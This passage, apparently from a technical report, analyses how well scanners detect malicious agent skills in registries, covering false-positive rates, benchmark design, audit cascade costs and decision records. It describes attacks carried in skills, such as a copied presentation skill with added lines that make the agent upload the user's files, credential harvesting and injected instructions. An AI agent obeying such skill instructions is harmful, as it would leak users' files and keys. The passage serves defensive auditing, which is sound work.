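False-positive rates from a benchmark may not carry over to a registry, because the benign skills differ. An auditor can check this without labelling any skills, because when malicious skills are rare, almost everything a scanner flags is a false alarm. If only 0.2% of skills are malicious, they add at most 0.2 percentage points to the share flagged. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cisco's scanner failed 14.0% of the skills it examined from the registry skills.sh. Unless malicious skills are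 much more common than the counts above suggest, its false-positive rate there was close to 14%. That is much lower than the 55% in the table, which counted any alert as a verdict of "malicious", but it would still mean about 14,000 false alarms in a registry of 100,000 skills.

### A precision of 1.1% against 99.6%

Liu and colleagues report a precision of 99.6% for their full pipeline and at most 1.1% for Cisco's rule scanner, which they call a ninety-fold improvement. The gap is probably real, but these figures exaggerate it because they come from different populations.

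The 1.1% precision is based on the assumption that the scanner caught every malicious skill. On a test set that was half malicious, a scanner that caught them all would have a precision of at least 50%, so the 1.1% must come from a population where malicious skills are rare. The 99.6% comes from a set of 300 skills, half of them malicious. The researchers took the malicious half from skills their pipeline had confirmed as malicious, and the benign half from skills its static triage had cleared. This leaves out the hard cases, such as legitimate penetration-testing tools.

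The reported number of false alarms doesn't quite fit either. An average of 0.6 per round over five rounds comes to three false alarms among 150 benign skills, which implies a precision closer to 98%. That is a false-positive rate of 2%, which would give a precision of only about 7% if 0.16% of skills were malicious.

A fairer comparison uses the funnel's results before human review. At that point, the static and sandbox stages together had a precision of 20.6% against the final labels, nearly twenty times the rule scanner's figure. The rest of the funnel's precision came from the reviewers. Relying on them casts little doubt on the 157 confirmed skills, since two people examined the evidence for each. The registries also removed all 157 after the researchers reported them, although a registry has little reason to keep a skill reported as malware.

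The researchers traced the rule scanner's false alarms to three causes. First, some rules ignored what the code was doing. One rule treated any call to a function named `compile` as possible code injection, although Python programs call `re.compile()` to prepare a text pattern for searching. Second, the scanner treated documentation and test files like code in use, so a made-up key in a test looked like a leaked credential. Third, it flagged routine maintenance, such as the command that clears a package cache during a Docker container build.

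The second cause is awkward to fix because agents follow a skill's documentation, so a scanner can't safely ignore commands that appear only there, as it could in ordinary software. Most of the faults in the 157 malicious skills were in SKILL.md. An auditor can more safely lower the priority of test files, after checking that neither the scripts nor the instructions use them.

### Five scanners on the same skills

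Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 distinct skills from three registries and GitHub. For 27,111 skills on skills.sh, they had results from five scanners: three that the registry uses (Agent Trust Hub, Snyk and Socket), Cisco's, and their own analyser based on GPT-5.3.

| Number of scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| None | 18,709 |
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
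| Four | 168 |
| All five | 33 |

Thirty-one percent of the skills drew an alert from at least one scanner, but only 0.12% drew alerts from all five. The GPT-5.3 analyser flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, little more than the 27% it flagged among all the skills.sh skills it examined. An alert from Cisco's scanner therefore hardly helped to predict one from the GPT-5.3 analyser.

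Agreement this low is to be expected when malicious skills are rare. If two scanners each caught every malicious skill in the example registry and wrongly flagged 10% of the benign ones, independently of each other, they would agree on only about 6% of the skills that either flags. Low agreement therefore suggests many false alarms, but it doesn't show how many attacks the scanners miss.

Blocking a whole repository because of one alert makes false alarms worse and mostly penalises authors for publishing many skills. The registry's own scanners flagged 19.3% of the skills in a larger skills.sh sample, but 45.9% of the repositories contained at least one flagged skill. Among repositories with a skill installed more than 1,000 times, the share was 61.4%. If each skill independently had a 19.3% chance of triggering an alert, a repository with ten skills would have an 88% chance of containing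 a flagged one.

### Code malware and semantic risk

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on ClawHub: VirusTotal, a set of static rules, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector. At least one of them flagged 52.8% of the 67,453 skills, and all three flagged 0.69%. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had an alert from only one scanner. Cohen's kappa was at most 0.082 for any pair of scanners, barely above the 0 expected by chance.

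The researchers then compared the alerts with ClawHub's final verdicts. The table shows the share of skills in each group that each scanner flagged.

| Registry's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static rules | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

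VirusTotal flagged most of the skills that had received a malicious verdict, while SkillSpector flagged most of the suspicious ones and hardly any of the malicious ones. Koc and colleagues attribute this difference to what each scanner inspects. VirusTotal's antivirus engines look for known malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector examines the instructions and declared capabilities for semantic risks, such as excessive authority or poorly disclosed data flows. Under this explanation, a disagreement about a skill doesn't necessarily mean that either scanner is wrong.

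The granola skill openly copies the user's meeting notes to local files, using the login session from the notes program. The registry rated it clean, but SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100. That score reflects the access a user accepts by installing the skill, which is no reason for an antivirus engine to flag it. Another skill, published by a well-known maintainer in the OpenClaw community, controlled a Roku television device. It was genuine, but it also accepted commands through Telegram without clearly disclosing this or restricting who could send them. The registry labelled it suspicious, which seems fair even if nobody doubts the maintainer's motives.

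Some kinds of alert are also much more informative than others. Koc and colleagues point out that SkillSpector raised more data-exfiltration alerts on clean skills than on suspicious ones, 1,196 against 996. But there were many more clean skills, so their alert rate was lower, at 2.9% against 3.9%. The difference was much larger for dangerous code execution alerts, which appeared on 0.7% of clean skills and 5.2% of suspicious ones.

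The explanation by surface is sound in principle, but the data support it less strongly than the table suggests. The verdicts came from a language model, GPT-5.5 in nearly all cases, which was given the scanners' results beforehand. VirusTotal's strong results on malicious skills may therefore partly reflect the weight the model gave them. The researchers acknowledge this and call the labels a "silver standard". They also work for the foundation behind ClawHub and for NVIDIA, so they have some interest in attributing SkillSpector's lack of alerts to a difference in scope.

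It is surprising that SkillSpector didn't flag 192 malicious skills, because many malicious skills on ClawHub have worked through their instructions, which SkillSpector reads. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of six scanners, its static rules alone caught about half of the malicious skills. Koc and colleagues count a missing or failed scan as "not positive", so SkillSpector may never have produced a result for some of the 192. It may also have missed attacks it should have caught.

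Voting would be a poor way to combine these scanners. A rule that blocked only skills flagged by all three would have caught at most 14 of the 206 malicious skills. A rule that blocked any flagged skill would have caught 156 of them and blocked 35,444 others. An auditor does better to handle each alert according to its type. A match with known malware is a reason to block the skill until someone has examined it, while an alert about broad access is a reason to check whether the skill's declared purpose needs that access.

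The registry's model also classified as malicious 50 skills that no scanner had flagged, using information such as who published them and their moderation history. A clean result from every scanner therefore doesn't remove the need to check where a skill came from.

### What the surrounding repository can explain

Many skills are part of a larger project on GitHub, but scanners usually examine only the skill's folder. A skill that starts containers and reads cloud credentials may look alarming by itself but ordinary inside a project for managing cloud servers.

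Holzbauer and colleagues tested how much this context matters. They began with skills that Cisco's scanner had rated high or critical and that their own GPT-5.3 analyser had also rated risky. Because one skill can appear in several repositories, they counted skill-repository pairs and found 8,153. They sampled 3,000 pairs and could download the repository for 2,887.

For each pair, a language model judged whether the skill fitted the project's subject, code and README, and whether the repository itself looked malicious. About 72% of the skills fitted the project's subject at least moderately, but only 38.5% fitted its code that well. The researchers combined these judgements with the repository's age, activity and popularity into a context score. In the end, they considered only 15 of the 2,887 pairs (0.52%) suspicious.

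The 0.52% includes only pairs in which the skill fitted the repository, the repository itself looked suspicious, and it wasn't a security tool. It is not the share of flagged skills that were malicious, because a malicious skill in a respectable-looking project would not be counted. Another 121 pairs had low context scores, meaning the project gave the skill little support or was itself immature, but a low score alone was not enough to include a pair in the 0.52%.

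The model also received only a small part of each project, at most 200 lines of the skill's instructions and the README and 100 lines from each of three other files. One of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed was an almost exact copy of a legitimate presentation skill, with three added lines that made the agent run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files. Such a copy could easily pass a check on whether the skill fits its project.

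Two reviewers also inspected 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged all 18 benign. This supports the conclusion that most alerts were false, but the sample is small. If 15% of the flagged repositories had been malicious, a sample of that size would still have contained none about one time in 20.

Repository context is most useful for explaining an alert. If a scanner flags a command, the auditor can look in the project for the reason it is there. But whoever writes a malicious skill can also write its README. The invoice twin could come with a well-written project about bookkeeping that wouldn't show who owns the address receiving the user's key, so a good context score shouldn't override a failed destination test.

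Control of the repository can also pass to someone else. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that linked to seven abandoned repositories, which another person could have taken over by registering the old account names. One of these skills had 2,032 recorded downloads. The researchers reserved the account names themselves to prevent a takeover. An auditor who relies on a repository's reputation should check who controls it now and install the copy that was examined.

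### Alerts from the maintainer's side

Maintainers see the same false alarms when scanners flag their own skills. In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a library of 163 skills for research tasks such as analysing gene activity or querying scientific databases. Their company, K-Dense, maintains the library and publishes the results of regular scans with Cisco's scanner. In August 2026, the scanner used Claude Opus 5 as its model.

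The August scan produced 988 findings and rated 147 of the 163 skills safe. Three rules produced 28 of the 34 critical findings. They fire when a package both reads an environment variable, where programs often keep API keys, and makes a network call. They therefore flag a skill that sends a database key to the database that issued it. In 8 of the 11 skills with a critical finding, the skill's own header listed a variable that looks like a credential.

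The maintainers call this pattern a systematic false positive. They had checked all 33 critical findings from a July scan and concluded that none was a real problem, but they were judging their own library and had not yet reviewed the August findings. They did fix one genuine fault found by a fourth rule, also for exfiltration.

Both invoice skills would trigger the same three rules, so turning those rules off would silence the alerts for both. A list of permitted destinations is a safer exception if each entry pairs a credential with the domain that may receive it. Someone independent of the skill's author has to confirm each pair, because otherwise the malicious twin's author could add one.

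Almost half of the findings, 449 of 988, concerned combinations of skills. One rule flagged 301 pairs as having complementary descriptions, but Kassis and colleagues found that it mostly matched common words. A library of 163 skills has 13,203 possible pairs, so a rule that wrongly flags only 2% of them produces hundreds of false alarms. Combinations can be dangerous, but an auditor should examine the ones that a particular agent will have.

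### How to read an accuracy claim

A scanner's published accuracy depends as much on the packages in the test as on the scanner itself. MalSkillBench, by Guo and colleagues, is a useful example because it is large and its construction is well documented.

To cover attacks that rarely appear in public collections, the researchers defined 108 combinations of where an attack sits (in code, instructions or both), what harm it does and how it is placed in the skill. A language model generated examples of each, and 3,214 passed a sandbox check. Two reviewers examined 300 of these and agreed with every label. The researchers added 703 real malicious skills, 27 samples from the test suites of existing scanners, and 4,000 benign skills.

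The table gives results for five scanners, including one from the software company Sentry. The last column applies each scanner's recall and false-positive rate to the registry with 200 malicious skills in 100,000.

| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision in the benchmark | Precision in the example registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry with a model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 80.5% | 0.8% |
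| Cisco with a model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 71.4% | 0.5% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 84.6% | 1.1% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 93.2% | 2.7% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 30% |

Sentry's scanner had the highest F1, 88.6%. But F1 can be misleading on a balanced test set. A prompt-injection detector called Attention Tracker flagged every skill in the benchmark, including the benign ones, and still got an F1 of 66.4%. VirusTotal got only 35.5%, even though a registry could act on its alerts and couldn't use Attention Tracker's.

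#### What counted as bad

Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh and found security weaknesses in 36.8% of them and critical ones in 13.4%, according to Holzbauer and colleagues. Guo and colleagues cite the same scan for 76 confirmed malicious payloads, fewer than two per hundred skills. A scanner's precision would differ greatly depending on which of these it was meant to detect. Semia's precision of 84.5%, for instance, was for "risky" skills, most of which were not malicious.

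Even the word "malicious" can mean different things. ClawHub gave that verdict to a browser skill that openly promoted ways around bot detection. The registry may reasonably refuse to distribute such a skill, but the skill doesn't necessarily attack the person who installs it. In MalSkillBench, a generated prompt injection counts as malicious even if the agent in the sandbox noticed and refused it. That rule is sensible for testing scanners, but it means the benchmark doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed.

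#### Where the benign packages came from

Testing a scanner on easy benign skills, such as the set that Liu and colleagues drew from unflagged skills, can make it look precise. Guo and colleagues instead used the most downloaded skills on ClawHub. Popular skills often install software, run commands and use credentials, which makes them a harder test for most scanners. Scanners may therefore raise fewer false alarms on a typical registry than the table suggests.

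For VirusTotal, though, the choice may have made the test easier, because all these skills had passed ClawHub's security screening, which uses VirusTotal. VirusTotal flagged 0.1% of the benign skills in the benchmark but 4.4% of the clean skills in the snapshot by Koc and colleagues. The two studies may also have counted weak signals differently. At the higher rate, VirusTotal's precision in the example registry would fall from 30% to about 1%.

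The malicious and benign skills should also come from the same kinds of source. MalSkillBench builds its generated attacks on skills from SkillsMP but takes its benign skills from ClawHub. A classifier trained on this data could learn to recognise the registry or the generating model's style instead of the attack. A fairer test would pair each altered skill with its original, much like the two invoice skills.

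#### Whether the scanner had seen the test before

Malicious skills are often near-copies of one another, so randomly dividing a collection into development and test sets can put versions of the same skill in both. The 85 brand-impersonation skills that Liu and colleagues found share 26 identical lines. A simple rule that looks for credential harvesting combined with downloading and executing remote code matches 83 of them but only 5 of the other 72 malicious skills. On a random sample of the whole collection, this rule would appear to catch 56% of attacks, but 7% would be a better guess for attacks from a new publisher.

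The real skills in MalSkillBench are similarly concentrated, since two accounts published most of them. Scanner rankings change sharply when only the real skills are counted: Snyk's scanner rises from 28.7% recall on the full benchmark to 77.2%, while AI-Infra-Guard falls from 86.6% to 74.0%. Results on the real skills show how a scanner would have handled the campaigns of early 2026, while the full benchmark gives equal weight to attacks that may be rare in practice.

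The tools used to build a benchmark can also overlap with the tools under test. The 27 samples from scanners' own test suites are one example, though they are too few to affect the totals. GPT-5.4-mini also helped decide which generated skills entered MalSkillBench, and both Cisco's scanner and AI-Infra-Guard used the same model during the test. Attacks whose effects that model couldn't recognise were less likely to enter the benchmark. There is no clear sign that this helped the two scanners, since Sentry's scanner used a Claude model and did better on attacks in the instructions.

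An auditor choosing a scanner should therefore look for results from a split that keeps all skills from the same publisher or campaign on one side. Ideally, the test skills also appeared after the developers had finalized the scanner's rules, prompts and thresholds. Without such results, the auditor can run the scanner on a few hundred recent skills from the relevant registry and read a random sample of those it flagged and those it passed. The flagged sample gives a direct estimate of precision. At a base rate of 0.2%, the passed sample will probably contain no malicious skills, so it gives almost no information about recall.

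## What an audit costs and in what order to run the checks

Running 100,000 skills in a sandbox for five minutes each would take 347 days on one machine. SkillsMetric could scan their instruction files in 12 minutes. Auditors of large collections therefore tend to use a cascade, running cheap checks on everything and expensive ones only on what the cheap ones flag. This can save a lot of money, but any malicious package that a cheap check clears never reaches the better ones.

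### What each check costs

Published cost figures cover different parts of the work, so the omissions matter as much as the numbers.

| Check | Cost per skill | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SkillsMetric | 0.007 seconds | Scripts, because the scan read only SKILL.md |
| SkillSieve's first layer | 0.038 seconds on a $440 computer | All later layers |
| SkillSieve's four questions, with a jury where needed | About $0.04 | Human review of unsettled cases |
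| Semia | A few minutes, usually under $1 | The auditor's check of the findings |
| Reasoning stage of the three-layer system | 109 seconds (median) | The static scan and a sandbox run of up to 300 seconds |

Chen and colleagues say SkillsMetric processes 142 skills a second and a model review about one, but they don't report measuring the model review's speed. The fastest model-based configuration that Yang and colleagues timed took 20.5 seconds per skill. A registry could still average one skill a second by running about 20 reviews at once, so the price of a review usually matters more than its duration.

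Wen and colleagues counted Semia's model calls instead of timing them, because the delay depends on how busy the provider is. Semia's fixed rules finish in under a second.

The reasoning stage in *The Devil Wears Markdown* took 156 seconds on average, and one run in twenty took more than 434 seconds. It was slowest, with a median of 320 seconds, when the models had only the skill's text and no evidence from other checks. The stage ran on eight data-centre GPUs, and a commercial model operated the sandbox. The researchers didn't measure the total cost.

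The price of model review varies widely. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, estimate that a cheap model could read 134,934 skills in full for $76, or $0.0006 each. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScreen*, paid between $0.0008 and $0.0088 per skill for a single answer from commercial models. Hou estimates $0.01 for one question and $0.04 for the full sequence. Semia's upper figure is more than a thousand times the $0.0006 estimate.

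Human review probably costs more than any of them, though none of these studies reports how long it took. Two researchers on the Etteib team independently read 359 flagged skills in full, and 121 cases remained disputed. If each reading took 15 minutes and the readers earned $60 an hour, the work would have cost about $10,800, compared with an estimated $110 for the model scans that produced the flags. Wen and colleagues say an auditor can confirm or dismiss a Semia finding in seconds, but they didn't measure this either, and checking one finding is a smaller job than judging a whole package.

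### SkillSieve's first layer

The first layer of SkillSieve uses no language model. It checks each skill against about 60 text patterns, parses scripts in three programming languages, and compares the skill's name with those of the 100 most popular skills. It also counts features of the instructions, such as outside addresses and urgent wording. A weighted formula combines the results into a score from 0 to 1, and any skill below 0.3 passes as safe.

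On 49,592 ClawHub skills, this took 31 minutes and sent 6,871 skills (13.86%) to the model. The expected cost per skill is

E[C] = c₁ + p₂(c₂ + p₃c₃)

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs of the three layers, p₂ is the share of skills that reach the model's four questions, and p₃ is the share of those that go on to the jury. With c₁ near zero, p₂ = 0.14 and $0.04 for the part in brackets, the average is $0.0056, which Hou rounds to $0.006.

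Hou estimates that auditing the whole archive with the cascade would cost $297, compared with $496 for asking a model one question about every skill. The first layer clears 86% of the skills, but the saving is only 40% because each remaining skill gets a better review that costs four times as much.

The saving also depends on how familiar the packages are. On 52 packages for Feishu, ByteDance's workplace platform, the first layer flagged 14 (27%), and the model then cleared 13 of them. At that flag rate, the average cost per package is about $0.011, slightly more than asking one question about every package.

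The first layer caught all 55 malicious skills in Hou's revised benchmark and flagged 32% of the 335 benign ones. But Hou set the threshold at 0.3 knowing that the lowest-scoring malicious skill in that benchmark scored 0.35. Even zero misses in a fresh test of 55 malicious skills would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. Attacks from new authors may also be harder to catch. A trained classifier that Hou tried in place of the formula had an F1 of 0.92 on ordinary test data, but only 0.67 on skills whose authors did not appear in its training data.

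Another 1,623 skills in the archive (3.3%) produced parsing errors. An auditor should send these skills to the next check, because a file that the scanner couldn't parse hasn't passed the scan.

### A budget for 100,000 skills

Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills, 200 of them malicious, and can choose between model review of everything, a cascade, and a cascade that ends in sandbox runs. The budget below makes these assumptions:

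- The first layer costs nothing, sends 13.86% of the skills to the model and misses no malicious ones.
- A model review costs $0.04, and the registry runs enough of them at once to finish one a second.
- The model review catches 94.5% of the malicious skills it reads. Of the benign skills that the first layer flagged, it wrongly flags 4.7%, as in Hou's benchmark (5 of 106). It flags no benign skill that the first layer would have cleared.
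- A sandbox run and its reasoning stage cost $1 and take 456 seconds, which is the full 300-second limit plus the average reasoning time. Together they catch 85% of the malicious skills they receive and wrongly flag 8.3% of the benign ones, as in *The Devil Wears Markdown*.
- Two people each spend 15 minutes on every skill that is still flagged at the end, at $60 an hour, and they always decide correctly.

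The sandbox price and the reviewers' time and pay are guesses, and the reviewers are assumed to judge every skill correctly. The assumption that the model never flags a benign skill the first layer would have cleared is also a guess, because Hou ran the model only on skills that had already been flagged.

| | Model review of all | Cascade | Cascade with sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviews | 100,000 | 13,860 | 13,860 |
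| Sandbox runs | 0 | 0 | 833 |
| Machine time | 28 hours | 5 hours | 110 hours |
| Model and sandbox fees | $4,000 | $554 | $1,387 |
| Skills for human review | 833 | 833 | 214 |
| Cost of human review | $25,000 | $25,000 | $6,400 |
| Total cost | $29,000 | $25,500 | $7,800 |
| Malicious skills caught | 189 | 189 | 161 |

The cascade cuts model fees by 86% but the total cost by only 12%, because human review costs far more than the models. If one person could settle each case in three minutes, human review would cost $2,500 and the cascade would cut the total by about half.

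Sandbox runs save another $17,700 by clearing 619 of the 833 flagged skills before anyone reads them. But 28 of those 619 are malicious, so the registry saves about $630 for each malicious skill it lets through. It could instead have reviewers read all 833 with the sandbox records. If the records cut each reading from 15 minutes to 5, this would cost about $9,700 and still catch 189 malicious skills.

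#### Why the model review comes before the sandbox

If a check costs c per package and passes a share p on to the next check, it costs c / (1 − p) for each package it removes. The cheapest sequence starts with the check that has the lowest cost per removal. In the budget, the first layer costs almost nothing per skill removed, the model review about $0.04 and the sandbox more than $1.

If each check gives the same answer wherever it runs in the sequence, the order changes the cost but not which packages remain flagged at the end. Letting a check clear packages causes the missed attacks, wherever that check runs. An early "malicious" verdict risks a false alarm instead. Hou tested a shortcut that accepted the trained classifier's most confident malicious verdicts without running the language models. It cut the number of skills sent to the models by 32% and left recall unchanged, but added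 two false alarms. Hou didn't add a similar shortcut for safe verdicts, because every threshold tried missed malicious skills from authors outside the training data.

Lookups of known malware therefore belong at the start, where a match can stop the installation but a missing match clears nothing.

### Testing the fifty-fold saving

A cascade catches a malicious package only if every stage flags it. Its recall is therefore a product,

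r = r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × …

where each term is a stage's recall on the malicious packages that reach it. No later stage can raise r above r₁. SkillsMetric caught 62.4% of the malicious skills in its test, so if it screened the registry at the same rate, about 125 of the 200 malicious skills would reach the model. The other 75 would be lost, however good the model was.

Chen and colleagues propose a cascade of this kind. They would block the highest-scoring skills automatically and have a model review the roughly 2% that static analysis can't classify with confidence. They estimate that this would cost about one-fiftieth as much as having a model review every skill. That is right for model fees, but processing time would fall only about 37-fold because each skill also needs 0.007 seconds of scanning.

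However, the 2% and the 62.4% come from about the same threshold, so an auditor can't get that saving without the loss. SkillsMetric classes a skill as safe only if it scores below 10. If every skill that scores 10 or higher went to the model, it would read 17.6% of all skills, and the saving would be less than six-fold. The paper doesn't report recall at a threshold of 10.

At $0.04 per review, the fifty-fold saving comes to $3,920 on 100,000 skills. With Hou's model review as the second stage, the cascade would catch 118 malicious skills, compared with 189 if the model reviewed every skill. The registry would save about $55 for each additional malicious skill it missed.

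The cap is even lower for attacks that leave little for a static scan to detect. SkillsMetric caught none of the host-destruction samples and 42% of the prompt injections, so a cascade that screens with it first could do no better on either. A model might well detect an instruction to delete the user's projects, but the screen would already have cleared the skill.

In Chen and colleagues' own sandbox test, Claude Opus 4.6 detected the threat in 84% of the skills that executed a binary file and 53% of those that fetched a remote script, while static analysis caught 42% and 28%. Static analysis did better on code hidden in other content, catching 93% against Claude's 56%. The samples were small, but they suggest that the two methods miss different attacks. Running both on every skill and investigating any that either one flags would catch more than a cascade, which requires both to flag the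 skill.

### A screen tuned for recall

The most direct remedy is to lower the screen's threshold until it misses very few malicious skills, and accept more reviews. SkillScreen is a small language model trained for this purpose. It reads the text of SKILL.md followed by the sentence "This AI agent skill is malicious" and estimates the probability that the text supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The probability of "supports" is the skill's risk score. Huang and colleagues trained the model on 6,814 labelled skills in under four hours on part of one graphics processor. On the same hardware, it scores 1,000 skills in about 4.5 minutes, so 100,000 would take about 7.5 hours, with no model fees.

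At its ordinary threshold, SkillScreen caught 95.6% of malicious skills from attack families that were not in its training data and flagged 3.3% of benign ones. The researchers also chose thresholds that gave 99% recall on separate validation data. The table compares the resulting screen with the other two.

| Screen | Recall | Share of skills sent on | Reduction in model reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
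| SkillsMetric, threshold 25 | 62% | 1.75% | 57-fold |
| SkillSieve's first layer | 55 of 55 | 13.9% | 7-fold |
| SkillScreen, familiar sources of benign skills | 99% | 20–24% | 4- to 5-fold |
| SkillScreen, unfamiliar sources | 99% | 56–64% | Under 2-fold |

When malicious skills are rare, the share of skills that SkillScreen sends on is close to its false-positive rate. For a registry that hasn't trained SkillScreen on its own benign skills, the results on unfamiliar sources are the better guide to that rate. In one of those sources, the malicious and benign skills were built from the same template and differed only in their commands, which displayed free disk space in the benign skills and deleted files in the malicious ones. SkillScreen flagged all 180, while GPT-5.5 read the commands and flagged none of the benign ones.

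Another reason commercial models were poor at this kind of screening is that, when asked for a probability, they gave only 13 to 60 different values across the whole test, so an auditor couldn't set a threshold finely. GPT-5.5 reached 99% recall only at a threshold where it also flagged 91% of the benign skills.

A high-recall screen is also wasted if the next stage misses many attacks. On unfamiliar sources, GPT-5.5 caught 43% of the malicious skills at its ordinary threshold. Huang and colleagues therefore warn that using it to filter SkillScreen's flags would lower the cascade's recall to about that level.

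SkillScreen reads only SKILL.md. On 200 malicious skills altered so that this file no longer contained evidence of malice, its recall at the high-recall threshold fell from 99.8% to 87.0%. A version that also reads the supporting files reached 99% recall with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, but its training and test packages came from the same benchmark.

### Reviewing some of what the screen cleared

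An auditor can estimate how many malicious packages a screen misses by running the full review on a random sample of the packages it cleared. If SkillsMetric screened the example registry, about 75 malicious skills would remain among the 98,250 cleared. A random sample of 3,900 cleared skills would have a 95% chance of including at least one malicious skill and would contain about three on average. At $0.04 per skill, reviewing the sample would cost about $160.

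Such a sample finds few of the missed attacks directly. But each one may reveal a rule the screen lacks, and rescanning the whole registry with a new rule costs almost nothing. Sampling is less practical when the screen is good. If SkillSieve's first layer missed 6% of the malicious skills, 12 would remain among about 86,000, and the auditor would need a sample of roughly 19,000 for the same chance of finding one. Reviewing that sample would cost more than all the model reviews in the cascade.

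It makes more sense to choose some packages by the harm they could do. Every skill for an agent that can make payments, delete shared files or read credentials should get the full review, whatever its screening score. This choice should depend on the agent's actual access, not the permissions the skill declares. Registry operators can't see that access, but they can select skills that ask for credentials or run commands. If one in ten of the skills cleared by SkillSieve's first layer qualified, the extra reviews would cost about $345.

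A company that installs 50 skills doesn't need a screen. Hou's full model review of all 50 would cost about $2, and Semia would usually cost less than $50. Even two human readings of every skill would cost $1,500 at the rates assumed above.

### Making the review itself cheaper

An auditor can have the model read less of each package instead of reviewing fewer packages. Locate-and-Judge, a system by Etteib and colleagues, first splits a skill into passages such as paragraphs, list items and code blocks. A very small language model then reads the whole skill, and the system measures how much attention that model gives each passage, meaning how strongly the passage influences the model's processing. The idea is that an injected command has to attract a model's attention to work. A larger model judges only the five highest-ranked passages, and the system flags the skill if any scores above a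 threshold.

A cascade can also run inside a single skill, with a first step selecting passages for a judge to score. The judge can't catch an injected passage that the first step leaves out. In a laboratory test with 21 malicious skills, the five passages selected by attention included the injected one 86% of the time. Counting suspicious keywords did equally well with five passages but worse with ten. The complete system caught 11 of the 21 malicious skills, and the same judge caught 10 when it scored every passage. Neither raised a false alarm on 120 benign skills. The judge caused most of the misses, so selecting passages better would help little.

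For 134,934 skills from three registries, the judge cost an estimated $34, compared with $76 when it read each skill in full. This 2.2-fold saving is well short of the "order-of-magnitude" reduction claimed in the abstract. The estimate also appears to cover only the judge, although the small model has to read every skill in full.

The better argument for Locate-and-Judge is its accuracy. Of the 131 skills that reviewers confirmed as malicious, it had flagged 109 and full reading had flagged 81. Etteib and colleagues think that long stretches of harmless documentation distract a model that reads everything. But full reading caught 22 skills that Locate-and-Judge missed, including 13 with one-line installation commands that Locate-and-Judge hadn't separated from the surrounding text. Running both on the whole collection would cost $110, much less than reviewing the flags. The number of attacks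 that both methods missed is unknown because the reviewers read only flagged skills.

SkillLite, published in September 2026, instead reduces how much the model has to work out. Its fixed analysers collect the suspicious operations and the surrounding lines for a compact model that runs on the auditor's own machine. Ou and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.905 on MalSkillBench and 0.966 on SkillTrustBench, at about 28 seconds per skill. On the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found in real registries, F1 was 0.807 at 19.4 seconds per skill. The method improved F1 over asking the same compact models directly in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks.

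Ou and colleagues describe SkillLite as 3.5 to 4.9 times faster than its strongest competitor, but that competitor took more than 90 seconds per skill. SkillLite is no faster than the quickest model-based scanner that Yang and colleagues timed. Its advantages are that it needs no commercial model and keeps private code in-house. One machine running SkillLite would need about a month to review 100,000 skills, or four to five days to review the 13,860 that SkillSieve's first layer would send on. If SkillLite were the only review after that layer and did as well as it did on Liu and colleagues' malicious skills, the cascade's recall would be at most about 74%.

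## Deciding, recording the decision and auditing again

After the checks, an auditor can approve a package, approve it with reduced permissions, send it to a person or refuse it. The choice depends on more than the findings. Two companies could get identical findings on the honest invoice skill and reasonably decide differently if one company's API key can only post totals and the other's can also authorise payments.

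### What each decision requires

| Decision | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Approve | The checks covered every file, the package passes the five tests, someone has confirmed who owns each destination, and the package loads nothing at run time that the audit didn't cover |
| Approve with reduced permissions | There is no sign of malice, but the package has too much access or an exploitable fault, and a control outside the package can contain the harm |
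| Send to a person | The evidence is incomplete or contradictory, or repeated reviews disagree |
| Refuse | A cited line or a recorded action shows known malware, concealed behaviour or data going to an unjustified recipient, or a person has looked and still can't rule out serious harm |

An alert or a risk score isn't enough to justify refusing an extension. Reducing an extension's permissions isn't a suitable compromise when malice is suspected, because an author who hid one transfer may have hidden others that the restrictions don't cover.

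A wrong refusal also has a cost. Let p be the probability that a package is malicious, B the value of a good package compared with the next-best option, and L the loss from a malicious one. Approving is better than refusing if

(1 − p)B > pL, or p < B / (B + L)

Suppose the invoice skill would save its user $2,000 of work and a malicious version would cost $50,000. Approving the skill is then better than refusing it if the probability that it is malicious is below 3.8%. In the example registry, only about 2% of the three-layer system's alerts were correct, so refusing a skill because of one such alert would be a mistake. Approving it has an expected gain of $960. Two human readings, costing $30 in total, would raise that gain to $1,930 if the readers always judged correctly. Restrictions that cut the possible loss to $5,000 would raise it to $1,860 without any reading. Auditors rarely know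 the probability or the possible loss this well, but the comparison shows why an alert should usually lead to human review or restrictions.

Users lose less from a refusal if another package does the same job. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that also proposes remedies. The researchers tested it on 1,587 skills from 75 popular GitHub repositories, and three outside analysts confirmed 53 of its 59 findings. The researchers saw no evidence of malice in the affected skills, and the analysts rated 41 of the 53 findings as low in severity. Refusing all these skills would have deprived users of useful tools over mostly minor faults. But the scanner found a replacement skill for 13 of the 16 findings in code, though two of the replacements were not tested.

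### What the record must hold

Another auditor should be able to check the decision from the record alone. The record therefore needs:

- the hash of every file, the version, and where the auditor obtained it
- the agent, accounts, tools and other extensions that the package will run with
- the version and settings of every scanner and model, the prompts, and the date of each lookup in an outside database
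- each finding with its file, line and exact quotation, including findings that someone dismissed
- the reasoning that leads from those lines to the decision
- unresolved doubts, and any content that a check skipped
- the decision and its conditions, who made it and when, and what will end it

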